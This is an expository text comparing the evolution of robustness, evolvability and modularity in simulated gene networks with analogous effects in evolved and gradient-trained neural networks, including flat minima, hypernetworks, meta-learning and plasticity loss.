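De Visser and colleagues sort explanations of robustness to mutation into three classes. In adaptive explanations, selection favors robustness because it protects a well-adapted trait from harmful mutations. In intrinsic explanations, robustness follows from the way the trait works, whether or not the robustness is useful. In congruent explanations, selection favors robustness to the environment, and robustness to mutation evolves as a correlated response because the same mechanism provides both.

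One problem with the adaptive explanation is that selection for robustness to mutations should be weak. A gene that buffers a trait against mutations helps only the individuals that carry them. If one offspring in 10,000 has a new mutation that affects the trait, perfect buffering can raise average fitness by at most 0.01%, even if every such mutation would be fatal. Changes in temperature or nutrition affect far more individuals, so selection for robustness to them should be much stronger, which makes the congruent explanation attractive.

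Siegal and Bergman favor an intrinsic explanation: canalization may be an inevitable consequence of complex development, and biologists should stop assuming it evolved through selection for an optimum. Their simulations still include selection, because networks that never reach a stable state are removed. They show that robustness can be a by-product of selection for reaching any stable state.

It is less certain how far this applies to real genes. *Why and how genetic canalization evolves in gene regulatory networks* (Rünneburger and Le Rouzic, 2016) replaced the switch-like genes with ones whose activity can take any value from 0 to 1 and rests at 0.2 when nothing regulates them. In the standard version, selection favored an activity of 0.5 in two of the six genes and left the other four free. After 10,000 generations, a random mutation typically changed the activity of the two selected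 genes by about 0.08. The unselected genes had become far more robust, with a typical change of 0.004. When selection instead favored one gene being fully off and another fully on, both became robust too.

Rünneburger and Le Rouzic identify two mechanisms behind these results. First, genes that are not under selection lose their influence on genes that are, so fewer mutations can do harm. Second, a gene can accumulate more activators than it needs to be fully on, or more repressors than it needs to be fully off, so losing one makes no difference. The second mechanism can't work at half activity, because any extra activator changes the result. Wagner's model and most of its successors select for genes that are fully on or fully off, so they probably overstate how easily canalization evolves. Many effects in the fruit fly embryo depend on intermediate amounts of protein, for which canalization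 is harder to evolve in this model.

Their results also give each side of the dispute some support. Networks that only had to reach a stable state, with no target for any gene, became very robust, as Siegal and Bergman would expect, though largely by lowering gene expression. But the rate and size of mutations affected robustness much more than the number of genes or connections. The adaptive explanation predicts this, because buffering is more useful when harmful mutations are common.

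Le Rouzic (2021), in *Gene network robustness as a multivariate character*, tested the assumption behind the congruent explanation, that one mechanism protects against different disturbances. He measured five properties of networks of this kind:

- how little the final pattern depends on noise in the starting activity;
- how well the network recovers from noise after it has settled;
- how little an inherited mutation changes the final pattern;
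- how little a mutation changes it when it strikes after the network has settled;
- how steady the activity is at the end of development.

The five were substantially correlated, so selection for one tends to improve the others. They were still distinct, and direct selection could make them evolve differently. Le Rouzic also cites simulations by Odorico and colleagues that selected networks for staying in a given state, without requiring them to reach it from other states. Those networks became robust to mutation but sensitive to the environment. A shared mechanism is therefore a reasonable expectation, but not a certainty.

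### Flat minima in trained networks

The nearest counterpart to canalization in ordinary training comes from noise. Engineers usually calculate each gradient from a small random batch of examples, so every step has some random error. If the loss near a minimum is ½hx², where x is the distance from the minimum and h is the curvature, then random displacements with variance σ² raise the average loss by ½hσ². The same noise therefore raises the loss less at a flat minimum, where h is small, than at a sharp one.

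The same noise also makes flat valleys easier to stay in. The earlier equation of Whitelam and colleagues describes both gradient descent with random noise of constant size and evolution by very small mutations. If either process runs long enough, the time it spends at any setting of the weights is proportional to e^(−kU), where U is the loss and k is the strictness of selection. The effective width of a valley is proportional to 1/√h, where h is its curvature, so the process spends ten times as long in a valley with a curvature of 1 as in an equally deep one with a curvature of 100. With many weights, these factors multiply, and the process spends about a thousand times as long in a valley with a quarter of the curvature in each of ten directions.

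No term in the loss rewards flatness here, so robustness to noise in the weights is a by-product, much as in Siegal and Bergman's networks. The calculation is only a rough guide to real training, which stops long before it has visited every valley and in which the noise varies with the batch and the position. But experimental results are consistent with it. In 2016, Keskar and colleagues found that training with small batches, which gives noisier gradients, tended to end in flatter regions than training with large ones.

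Flatness also depends on how one measures a disturbance to the weights. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn, and the correct product of the weights is 1. Networks with weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) behave identically. Adding 0.05 to each weight changes the first product to 1.10 and the second to 1.51, so the second network looks much more fragile. Increasing every weight by 5% instead gives 1.10 in both. Dinh and colleagues used this kind of rescaling in 2017 to show that a sharp minimum can generalize as well as a flat one. Anyone claiming that one network tolerates more noise than another therefore has to state whether the noise was proportional to the weights.

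### How weight noise differs from mutation

For a single network, adding noise to the weights is equivalent to mutating the genome under a direct encoding, but not under an indirect one. Let J again be the sensitivity of the outputs to the weights, and H the sensitivity of the weights to the genes. Noise ν in the weights changes the outputs by Jν, while a mutation δ changes them by JHδ. At a flat minimum in weight space, random noise changes the outputs little, but a mutation can still change them substantially, because H can magnify it or point it in one of the few directions where the loss rises steeply.

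Mutations of a generator also tend to change many weights in the same way, whereas noise usually changes each weight independently. Suppose an output is the weighted sum of 16 signals of strength 1. If a mutation raises all 16 weights by 0.1, the output rises by 1.6. If each weight instead receives an independent error of typical size 0.1, the errors partly cancel, and the output typically changes by 0.4.

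Mutations are also inherited. A population can evolve toward genotypes whose mutants still work, because those genotypes leave more surviving descendants. Damage to a finished network does not have this effect unless robustness to damage affects which genotypes reproduce.

### A robot controller with and without development

In a robot experiment, Saad Saoud compared direct and developmental encodings under the same selection and measured several of these disturbances separately. Each encoding had 30 evolutionary runs, paired so that both encodings started from the same genomes. Each run evolved a population of 64 controllers for 90 generations.

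| Median over 30 runs | Direct | Developmental |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness of the best controller | 1.610 | 1.475 |
| Share of small mutations that leave a viable controller | 0.906 | 0.648 |
| Variety of controllers within reach of small mutations | 1.124 | 1.542 |
| Locality | 0.574 | 0.394 |
| Fitness lost when two good parents recombine | 0.161 | 0.766 |
| Share of viable offspring after recombination | 0.997 | 0.763 |
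| Fitness lost when one module of the finished controller fails | 0.491 | 0.363 |

The developmental version's final fitness was lower by a median of 0.231 within pairs, but this difference was not reliable (95% interval from 0.342 lower to 0.176 higher). The other differences in the table were consistent across runs.

Locality is the degree to which small changes in genotype cause small changes in phenotype. Saad Saoud measured it by mutating an evolved genome many times and correlating the size of each genetic change with the size of the resulting change in the controller. A perfect correlation would be 1. Even the direct encoding reached only 0.574, probably because it limits the range of each value, so changing a gene already at its limit may have no effect.

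The developmental encoding produced more variety, but a larger share of its variants failed. This may be partly because development magnified each mutation, since mutations of the same size in both genomes left the developmental mutants more widely spread. A fairer test of viability would adjust the mutation rate until both encodings changed the controller by the same amount on average. Magnification alone cannot explain the lower locality, because multiplying every change by the same factor does not change a correlation. Development must also have made the size of a mutation's effect less predictable.

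Recombination caused the greatest loss. Each child takes some genes from one parent and the rest from the other. Under the direct encoding, each of the child's values therefore comes from one of its parents, but under the developmental encoding, genes from both parents interact over many steps, so the child's values can differ from both parents'. Saad Saoud suggests that developmental encodings may need rules about which parents can mate, or evolved buffering of development. Evolved buffering fits the gene-network models, in which the first networks were sensitive to mutation and robustness evolved later.

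Saad Saoud also damaged controllers during development by setting three neighboring cells to zero. The finished controller lost a median of 0.001 in fitness when at least eight steps of development remained, but 1.385 when at most two remained, which is nearly the total fitness of a typical best controller. The controllers had never been selected for recovery from damage, and no error signal guided it. The later steps brought the system back to almost the same end point, as the walls of Waddington's valley would.

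The experiment does not show why the same developmental process absorbs early damage but magnifies mutations. The genome sets the starting state, so a process that erased every difference in starting state would produce the same controller from every genome. Mutations and early damage must therefore affect development differently. Recovery from early damage is not an advantage over the direct encoding, which has no developmental stage to damage, but it would matter for machines that physically assemble themselves under noisy conditions.

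The genome was no smaller than the controller, so these results concern the developmental process and do not show how mutation would affect a controller grown from a compressed genome.

### Trained and generated weights under noise

Hamidi and colleagues trained a compressed description by gradient descent, so their comparison separates the encoding from the update rule. Their networks receive a stream of zeros and ones and have to report, for example, whether an odd number of the last n digits were ones. Training begins with n = 2. When the network succeeds more than 98% of the time, the researchers add a copy of its module to handle n = 3, and so on, up to 40 in the networks they tested for robustness. All the modules have the same internal connections, and the direct and indirect versions of the network differ only in the connections from each module to the next. In the direct version,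 gradient descent adjusts these weights individually. In the indirect version, a small hypernetwork generates each weight from the index numbers of the two neurons and the module, and gradient descent adjusts the hypernetwork.

The generated connections were much more regular. From one module to the next, they had an average correlation of 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 for the directly trained ones. To measure this another way, the researchers broke the weights down into components, which are basic patterns that add up to the whole. To reconstruct the weights of the first 30 modules with 90% accuracy, they needed 2 to 4 components for the generated weights and 21 to 26 for the trained ones. (Another passage gives 2 to 6 and more than 25.)

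Hamidi and colleagues then added noise to the connections between modules:

W̃ = W + ε Δ/‖Δ‖

W is the table of weights connecting one module to the next, and Δ is a table of random numbers of the same size. Dividing by ‖Δ‖, the overall size of Δ, keeps the total noise at ε. In modules with fewer than 60 neurons, the generated weights withstood the same noise significantly better. In larger modules, both versions were more robust and the gap narrowed. The result held for two memory tasks, with eight training runs for each version and module size.

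Regularity may explain the advantage. When many weights follow one pattern, independent errors in them tend to cancel, as in the example with 16 signals. Hamidi and colleagues did not test this explanation, which they could have done by, for instance, forcing directly trained weights to be equally regular.

They added the same absolute amount of noise to both versions, although the two sets of weights differed in scale, and this limits the conclusion. If the total size of one set is 20 and that of the other is 10, noise of 5 is a 25% disturbance to the first and a 50% disturbance to the second. The generated weights may therefore have had an advantage only because they were larger, just as scale gave the network with weights (1, 1) an advantage in the earlier example. Repeating the test with noise proportional to the weights would show whether scale explains the advantage.

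The formula also affects the comparison between module sizes. It spreads a fixed total error over the M² weights in a module of M neurons, so the typical error per weight is ε/M. With ε = 4.6, that is 0.23 in a module of 20 neurons and 0.06 in one of 80. Part of the robustness of large modules, which Hamidi and colleagues attribute to redundancy, may come from this smaller error per weight.

The experiment also added noise to the weights rather than to the hypernetwork that generated them, so it tested robustness to damage in the phenotype, not to mutation. A mutation would change the hypernetwork, which could alter the connections between all the modules at once, and such errors would not cancel in the same way. A hypernetwork can therefore be fragile to mutation even if the weights it generates tolerate noise well.

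### Which disturbances each encoding resists

Direct encodings have so far been more robust to mutation and recombination than developmental ones. Saad Saoud's robots are the clearest case. In the walking robots of Clune and colleagues, HyperNEAT's mutations were more often very beneficial than those of direct encodings, but also more often very harmful. Development need not reduce robustness, however. Flies tolerate a great deal of genetic variation, and simulated gene networks become robust to mutation when they have to reach a stable state and have enough generations to evolve. An engineer who adds a developmental stage to an evolutionary algorithm should not expect that robustness from the first generation.

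Developmental encodings can recover from damage during construction if enough of the process remains. A static generator such as a CPPN has no intermediate stages in which to recover, but if it is intact, it can replace damaged weights exactly.

For damage to the finished network, the evidence slightly favors indirect encodings. The developmental controllers lost less when a module failed, and the generated weights did better under noise in small modules, though that second result might disappear if the noise were proportional to the weights. Which kind of robustness matters more depends on how people use the network. If engineers train a network once and then run it on unreliable hardware, tolerance of weight noise matters most, because the network never has to survive a mutation. Robustness to mutation matters when a population has to keep evolving, since fragile inheritance does harm in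 every generation.

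## How past selection shapes future variation

Robustness seems likely to slow evolution because it reduces the variation that selection can act on, but how much depends on which variants disappear. In 1996 the biologists Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg argued that the genotype-phenotype map itself evolves, so the variants that mutation produces can become more useful over time. Suppose an animal can chew only if its upper and lower jaws are the same length. If separate genes set the two lengths, nearly every mutation causes a mismatch, but if one gene sets both, a mutation gives longer or shorter jaws that still fit together. Wagner and Altenberg expected complex organisms to adapt best when variation is modular, meaning that each gene affects traits that serve one function and leaves other traits alone.

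Selection cannot favor a genotype-phenotype map for variants that the map will produce a thousand generations later. *Development and selective grain make plasticity 'take the lead' in adaptive evolution* points out that each individual has only one genotype. In any one generation, selection therefore acts on a single phenotype from the range that mutation could produce. Improving that range would ordinarily take competition between lineages over many generations.

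### Robustness and access to new phenotypes

Two genotypes are neighbors if one mutation separates them. A robust genotype has many neighbors with the same phenotype and therefore few with a new one, so robustness and evolvability conflict for a single genotype. In 2008, Andreas Wagner used computed shapes of RNA molecules to argue that this conflict disappears when one considers all the genotypes that share a phenotype.

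Suppose every genotype has 30 neighbors, each one mutation away. If 10 genotypes produce a fragile phenotype, and 20 neighbors of each have a different phenotype, at most 200 mutations lead to something new. If 10,000 genotypes produce a robust phenotype, and only six neighbors of each have a different one, up to 60,000 mutations do. Many of these will lead to the same few phenotypes, or to nothing that works. Still, a population that drifts through the larger set can reach more new phenotypes while keeping the old one. This holds only if single mutations connect the set, different parts of it border on different phenotypes, and the population has time to spread.

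Real genotypes often meet the first two conditions. *The architecture of an empirical genotype-phenotype map* (Aguilar-Rodríguez, Peel and colleagues, 2018) used measurements of which of the 32,896 distinct eight-letter DNA sequences bind each of 525 proteins that regulate genes. The sequences that bind a given protein usually include one large connected set, and the sets for different proteins overlap and border on each other throughout.

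In *Robustness and innovation in synthetic genotype networks*, Santos-Moreno, Tasiudi and colleagues (2023) built more than 20 small gene networks in *E. coli*. In most of them, three genes repress one another, and the sugar arabinose switches on the first. The original network makes a green protein only at intermediate amounts of arabinose, which gives a green stripe along a gradient, much as genes in a fly embryo form bands. Several changes to the strength or number of repressions left the green stripe in place, but adding one particular repression replaced it with a blue stripe.

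The researchers then modeled all 1,873,152 networks that their parts could form. About 80% made no stripe, and the rest divided evenly between green and blue. Single changes connected all the networks with the same phenotype. One blue-stripe network had 42 neighbors, of which 37 also made a blue stripe, one made a green stripe and four made neither. It was therefore 88% robust and still one change away from a new pattern. (A single change here could replace as many as 20 DNA letters, so it is often larger than a natural point mutation.)

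Networks in which the blue and green genes repressed each other were more evolvable but less robust. Andreas Wagner accepts this trade-off for individual genotypes but argues that robust phenotypes as a whole are more evolvable. Santos-Moreno and colleagues could not test that claim because they had only three broad phenotypes.

### Genes selected together become linked

A large connected set gives a population access to more variants, but it does not make those variants any better suited to the environment. Watson, Wagner and colleagues (2014), in *The Evolution of Phenotypic Correlations and "Developmental Memory"*, proposed a way in which selection can do that. In their model, the genotype has two parts. A list G sets the starting activity of each gene in the embryo, and a table B holds the genes' effects on one another. Kounios, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Resolving the paradox of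 evolvability with learning theory*, use the same model and let development run for ten steps:

P(t + 1) = P(t) + tanh(B P(t)) − 0.2 P(t)

P holds the traits and starts equal to G. Tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, and the last term makes activity decay. The environment favors a target S, which lists a direction, +1 or −1, for each trait. Fitness rises with the sum of S_i P_i over all traits. At first B contains only zeros, so each gene sets one trait.

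Suppose a mutation adds a small amount ε to b_ij, the effect of gene j on gene i. In one step of development, this changes trait i by about ε P_j, which changes fitness in proportion to ε S_i P_j. Once selection on G has brought trait j close to its target, P_j has the same sign as S_j. A positive ε then increases fitness if the environment favors the same direction for both traits, and a negative ε does so if it favors opposite directions.

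This matches psychologist Donald Hebb's rule for the brain, in which a connection strengthens when the neurons it joins are active together. Watson and colleagues note in *Evolutionary Connectionism* that Hebbian learning reinforces frequent combinations, whereas reinforcement learning reinforces rewarded ones. Selection works like reinforcement learning, but both types of learning reinforce the same combinations when the current phenotype is already fairly good.

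Each change to B immediately increases fitness by pushing the current traits further in the favored direction, so neither foresight nor competition between lineages is necessary. Selection for these changes would be weaker in an organism that gained nothing from expressing its traits more strongly.

### Two alternating targets

An example with four genes shows what such a table stores. The environment alternates between target X, (+, +, +, +), and target Y, (+, +, −, −). Suppose each exposure to a target changes every interaction by 0.1 in the direction that helps produce that target.

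| Interaction | Change under X | Change under Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between genes 1 and 2 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Between genes 3 and 4 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Between the two pairs | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Of each gene with itself | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 |

The table has kept the relations that held under both targets and lost the one that changed. An embryo with G = (0.6, −0.2, 0.1, −0.5) fits neither target, but after ten steps its traits are (1.21, 1.13, −1.14, −1.20), which is pattern Y. Development has changed the signs of traits 2 and 3 to match their partners.

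If mutations then raise gene 3 from 0.1 to 0.9, traits 3 and 4 both become positive and the phenotype switches to X, even though gene 4 has not changed. Without interactions, trait 4 would have stayed negative until gene 4 itself changed sign. Pleiotropy helps here because the two traits have always needed to change together.

The same pleiotropy would be harmful in an environment that favored a positive trait 1 and a negative trait 2. Development magnifies the sum of genes 1 and 2 about sixfold and shrinks the difference between them to about a tenth, so almost no embryo would develop that combination.

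This network can produce only X, Y and their mirror images, in which every sign is reversed. The mirror images follow from the symmetry of the equation. With two targets, therefore, the network reproduces past phenotypes but generates no meaningfully new combinations.

### Generalizing to unseen combinations

In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) asked when such a network can produce phenotypes beyond those it has memorised. Their phenotype is a schematic insect with four parts, such as antennae and front wings. Four traits determine each part, and each part has two useful states, present and absent. Not counting mirror images, this gives a class of eight insects. They selected for only three of these in turn, an approach related to modularly varying goals, in which successive tasks recombine the same subproblems. They then fixed B, developed 5,000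 random embryos and counted the insects that appeared.

The simulation follows a single genotype that stands for the population average. A mutation to G or B survives if it raises fitness in the current environment. The interactions in B change much more slowly than G does. Over 24 million generations, the outcome depended on how long each target lasted:

| Generations per target | Phenotypes that development came to favor |
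|---|---|
| 2 | A compromise that matched none of the three targets |
| 40,000 | All three targets and, less often, three unseen insects from the class |
| 2 million | The first two targets |
| 4 million | The first target only |

When targets changed every two generations, the network learned only their average. When they changed very slowly, the first target fixed development so firmly that later ones had little effect. Kouvaris and colleagues compare both failures to underfitting in machine learning, where a model misses the pattern in its training data, and link them to learning rates that are too low or too high.

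No rate of change produced the whole class evenly. Even at intermediate rates, development favored the three past targets over the other five insects. The researchers call this overfitting, which in machine learning means fitting accidents of the training examples at the expense of performance on new ones. The overfitting worsened with time. The network's output at first moved closer to both the three targets and the whole class, but later it kept moving closer to the targets while moving away from the class.

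A small calculation suggests why. Write + or − for the state of each part, and suppose the three targets are ++++, ++−− and +−+−. Any two parts agree in one or two of the three targets, which gives them a correlation of −1/3 or +1/3 even though they are really independent. With three examples, such correlations cannot average out to zero. Adding up how well the six pairs of parts in each insect fit these correlations gives a score of 2/3 for each target, 0 for four of the unseen insects and −2 for the fifth, +−−+. A network that stores these correlations will be biased towards the targets and strongly biased against +−−+. One insect in the class was also missing in the simulations.

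### Noise and the cost of connections

Engineers reduce overfitting by adding noise to the training data or penalizing complicated models. Kouvaris and colleagues tried the biological counterparts of these methods, keeping each target in place for 20,000 generations.

Adding random noise to the target in every generation made the unseen insects somewhat more common but only delayed overfitting. A penalty proportional to the square of each interaction's strength, which favors weak connections, gave a similar improvement that lasted. Neither method produced the missing insect.

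A cost proportional to the strength itself favors few connections, and it worked far better. Development then produced all eight insects in the right proportions, although selection had favored only three. Suppose strengthening an interaction within a part brings a benefit of 1 per unit, and strengthening one between parts brings 1/3. A cost of 0.5 per unit eliminates the second kind and leaves the first. A cost on the squared strength is close to zero for a very weak interaction, so it shrinks both kinds but eliminates neither. An earlier version of the paper, *How Evolution Learns to Generalise* (2015), reports the same pattern in the evolved interactions, where the pressure for few connections removed weak accidental correlations and kept those that held in every environment.

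To test whether this helped evolution itself, the researchers fixed each evolved B and let only G evolve toward each of the eight insects, with 1,000 runs per target and up to 2,500 generations per run. Networks evolved under noise or connection penalties adapted faster than the controls, but only those evolved under the penalty favoring few connections reliably reached all eight targets.

### Where the result fails

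The benefit depends on future environments resembling past ones. If a new environment favored a partly formed antenna, a network that had learned to make only whole antennae would do worse than one with no interactions. The penalty on connections also suits this task unusually well because the four parts are independent. In other tasks, it would remove weak correlations between parts even where they are real and useful.

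The strength of the pressure also matters. A cost weight between about 0.15 and 0.35 gave perfect generalization, but at 0.4 the network learned nothing because no interaction was worth its cost. With too little cost or noise, the network overfitted again. No one tunes these settings in natural evolution, so the simulations show that selection can produce generalization under suitable conditions, but not how often those conditions occur in nature.

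The memory of a gene network is also limited. Szilágyi, Szabó and colleagues (2020), in *Phenotypes to remember*, used gene activities that cannot be negative, which is more realistic than a scale from −1 to 1. They also required the network to develop a different embryo into a different adult in each environment. A population of 100 individuals evolved networks that could do this for three environments. In networks that the researchers built by formula, every additional 100 genes allowed only about two to six more of these embryo-to-adult pathways, depending on how many genes were active at once. Beyond that limit, the pathways required conflicting settings of the same gene interactions. Selection in one environment could also disrupt development in another, at least until the other environment returned.

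The networks tolerated changes in the embryo very well, random changes in all the interactions moderately well, and the deletion of interactions poorly.

Other simulations support the basic mechanism but suggest a smaller benefit. In *The evolution of genetic covariance and modularity*, mutations came to affect two traits together when the traits' best values rose and fell together, but not when they changed independently. Draghi and Whitlock (2012) found similar correlations in populations that had evolved to adjust their development to the environment. Those populations also had more genetic variation than populations from a constant environment, but did not respond to selection much faster. Their genetic correlations changed rapidly, so the effects of past selection on these correlations may not last.

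### Trained networks that learn faster

A trained network also carries its history into later learning. Pretraining on a large task often makes a related task much easier, as photographs did for house numbers in the experiments of Shuvaev and colleagues. Here the easier learning is a by-product. Meta-learning aims for it directly. A method called MAML, which Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017, looks for starting weights w that minimize

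Σ L_k(w − η ∇L_k(w))

where L_k is the loss on task k and η is the step size. Each term is the loss after a step of learning, so the method rewards weights that are easy to improve, even if they perform badly as they are.

Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, a preprint that eLife published in August 2026 with its reviews, do something similar by selection. On their main task, a network learns facts about living things, such as that a canary can fly. Each generation works as follows:

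1. Every network in the population trains on the task by gradient descent for 100 epochs, or passes through the data.
2. The algorithm selects the three networks that perform best after training.
3. Their offspring inherit the weights the parents had before training, with small random changes.

Unlike the networks in Shuvaev's experiment, the offspring therefore inherit nothing that their parents learned. Learning affects what they inherit only through selection, an influence that biologists call the Baldwin effect.

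After 4,000 generations, the evolved networks performed the task no better before training than the first generation had. But they needed only 148 epochs of training to reach over 99% accuracy, compared with 1,597 for networks with random weights. Ordinary networks first learned to tell plants from animals and then birds from fish, while the evolved ones learned to separate all the categories at once. In a second task, balancing a pole, evolved networks also failed without further training, though their movements partly matched those of successful networks.

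The speedup is large, but Midler and Vazquez evolved and tested the networks on the same task, so it doesn't show whether the networks would learn new tasks faster. With 100 networks per generation, evolution also used about 40 million epochs of training to save roughly 1,450, which is worthwhile only if many later learners reuse the result. One reviewer asked for a control that trains a network briefly, adds noise and repeats, to show how much selection contributed. The other considered the algorithm a rediscovery of ES-MAML, a 2020 version of MAML that finds the starting weights by evolution. The same reviewer suggested that evolution had simply pushed the network's representations of all the items apart, which would make any set of facts about them easier to learn.

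### Trained networks that stop learning

Long training can have the opposite effect. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a sequence of 2,000 tasks, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of image apart. With ordinary backpropagation, accuracy fell from about 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, roughly the level of a network with no hidden layers. Accuracy was measured on each new task, so the drop reflects a reduced ability to learn rather than forgetting of earlier tasks. Over time, many units stopped responding to any input, the weights grew, and the remaining units became more redundant.

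The networks kept learning well when the algorithm continually replaced a few little-used units with new random ones. Penalizing large weights also helped, as connection costs did in the gene networks. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle et al., 2024) found that several separate mechanisms contribute to plasticity loss, so correcting only one is often not enough.

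Language models can show a related problem. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer et al., 2025) compared versions of a model with a billion parameters. After the same kind of instruction training, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, scored over 2% lower on several benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The paper attributes this to weights becoming more sensitive to any change as pretraining continues. This is nearly the reverse of canalization, because the overtrained language model changed too easily and lost abilities it already had, whereas the overfitted gene network was hard to move to a new phenotype.

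### Encoding or history?

Kounios and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of an indirect encoding from that of past selection. Their phenotype is a picture of 100 pixels, and fitness depends on whether neighboring pixels relate to each other as they do in a target picture of concentric squares. Only the target and its negative satisfy every relation. Evolution easily produces patches that are correct inside but don't match at their borders. Fixing a border requires flipping every pixel in a patch, and the first few flips lower fitness, so a population can get stuck.

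The experiment consisted of 1,600 episodes. In each one, G started from random values and evolved for 5,000 generations, while B changed slowly and carried over to the next episode. With a direct encoding, evolution failed to find either perfect picture in 1,000 attempts. With the final B, it succeeded from all 1,000 random starting points.

The gene network had no such advantage in the first episodes, when its pictures were about as good as the direct encoding's. Random interaction tables also produced much worse pictures than the evolved one, so an indirect encoding was not enough without past selection. On a second set of landscapes, where the relations between traits were random and partly conflicting, the evolved maps reached good solutions more reliably than the direct encoding, but their best solutions were no better.

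The direct encoding could not have benefited from history in this design, because randomizing G between episodes erased everything it had stored. But a neural network's weights can store relations between behaviors, as B stores relations between traits, because each weight affects many outputs even when each gene sets only one weight. The networks of Midler and Vazquez had directly encoded weights and still evolved to learn faster.

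Evolvability therefore requires some heritable structure that affects many traits at once and persists from one task to the next, but that structure doesn't have to be a generator such as a CPPN. A CPPN supplies regularities such as symmetry from the first generation, which helps if the tasks share them, while an evolving B has to acquire its regularities through selection.

A varied history is not enough to keep a network learning well either. After 2,000 different tasks, the networks of Dohare and colleagues learned worse than at the start. One possible reason is that the same weights had to solve the current task and preserve the ability to learn the next one. In the gene networks, by contrast, G adapts quickly and B slowly. In the picture experiment, G also started afresh in every episode, somewhat like the replaced units that kept Dohare's networks learning.

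Picbreeder combined an indirect encoding with constantly changing selection, so its results cannot show which of the two made its images easy to evolve further. An experiment to separate them would need to evolve both directly and indirectly encoded networks under two conditions, a single task and a varied series of tasks. Each group would need the same amount of computation and a final test on tasks not used during evolution.

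## What makes evolved and trained networks modular

A penalty on connections allowed the gene networks of Kouvaris and colleagues to produce combinations that selection had never favored. A similar penalty makes neural networks more modular, and so can goals that change while their subproblems stay the same. Researchers found both effects on modularity using direct encodings. HyperNEAT, an indirect encoding, tends to produce almost fully connected networks unless researchers penalize connections or add a bias toward short ones.

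### Wiring, function and variation

Researchers often measure modular wiring with a score called Q. They divide the neurons into modules and calculate

Q = Σ [L_s/L − (d_s/2L)²]

The sum runs over the modules. L is the number of connections in the network, L_s is the number inside module s, and d_s is the number of connection ends attached to that module's neurons. The first term is the share of connections that stay inside the module, and the second is the share expected if the ends were paired at random. A program searches for the division of the network into modules that gives the highest Q.

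Suppose a network has four inputs and four hidden neurons, half of them on the left and half on the right, and each input connects to the two hidden neurons on its own side. Each module then contains four of the eight connections and eight of the 16 ends, so

Q = 2 × [4/8 − (8/16)²] = 0.5

This is the maximum for two modules. One extra connection between the sides lowers Q to 2 × [4/9 − (9/18)²] = 0.39, and connecting every input to every hidden neuron lowers it to 0.

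A high modularity score does not show that the modules do separate jobs. Eight neurons in a single chain score 0.38 because a sparse network is easy to cut into pieces. Modular function has to be tested separately, for example by damaging one module and checking whether only one ability suffers.

An indirect encoding can make variation non-modular even when a network's wiring and function are modular. Suppose one weight carries a signal on the left side of a network and another carries one on the right, with no connection between the sides. If separate genes set the two weights, and each weight has a variance of 1, the genetic covariance matrix G is [[1, 0], [0, 1]], and selection can change either side alone. If one gene sets both weights, as an indirect encoding allows, G becomes [[1, 1], [1, 1]], and the sides can only change together, even though they are still unconnected.

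### Goals that share subproblems

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved networks to detect objects on an artificial retina with four pixels on the left and four on the right. Each side can show 16 patterns, half of which count as objects. In one environment the network has to detect whether both sides show an object, and in the other whether at least one does. Both tasks require it to recognize the objects on each side.

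*Evolving Artificial Neural Networks with Generative Encodings Inspired by Developmental Biology* (Clune, 2010) reports that the networks took a median of 21,000 generations to reach 95% accuracy when the first goal stayed fixed. When the goal switched every 20 generations, they took 2,800 generations and became more modular. After a switch, they adapted in about three generations, often through one mutation.

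Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) studied such changing goals in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, using a model simple enough to solve exactly. To illustrate the idea with two weights, let an output equal aL + bR, where L and R are signals from the left and right. The output depends only on the left if b = 0. In one environment, L and R are both 1 and the output should be 1, so any weights with a + b = 1 work, including 0.5 and 0.5. In the other, L is 1, R is −1 and the output should still be 1, which requires a − b = 1. Only a = 1 and b = 0 satisfy both conditions. A network that starts at (0.5, 0.5) and makes the smallest change that fits the second environment arrives at these weights, and later switches require no further change.

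Alternating goals did not produce modular networks when Clune tried the retina task with a different direct encoding from Kashtan and Alon's, and accuracy was lower than with the first goal fixed. Clune suspects this is because the weights in the new encoding could take any value. Kashtan and Alon apparently allowed only a few discrete values, so one mutation could switch a network between the two goals.

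The type of mutation may matter too. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* compares mutations that add a random number to the strength of an interaction with mutations that multiply the strength by a random number. Adding 0.2 to an interaction of 0.01 makes it 21 times as strong, while multiplying it by 1.2 only raises it to 0.012. Weak interactions therefore tend to stay weak under multiplication, and populations accumulate networks with few strong interactions. With modular goals, multiplication led to modular structure and addition did not. The encoding was the same in both cases, so this difference is an effect of the update rule.

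Nobody knows how many natural environments change in the required way, or fast enough. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) proposes an explanation that does not need a changing goal. A multicellular organism has to produce different patterns of gene activity in different parts of its body from a single genotype. Modularity lets it gain a new pattern without disrupting the old ones.

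### A cost on connections

Real connections take material, space and energy, so selection should favor having fewer or shorter ones even when the environment stays the same. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested whether this pressure is enough to produce modules. They used the retina task with the fixed goal of finding objects on both sides. Each run evolved 1,000 directly encoded networks for 25,000 generations. Fifty runs selected for accuracy alone, and another 50 also selected for a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. To keep accuracy more important, the algorithm used the connection cost in only a quarter of its comparisons.

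| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Runs in which the best division into two modules separated left from right inputs | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with neurons that solved each side's subproblem perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Median generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

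The adaptation tests used only networks that had already solved their first task perfectly, so lower starting accuracy cannot explain why networks without a connection cost adapted more slowly.

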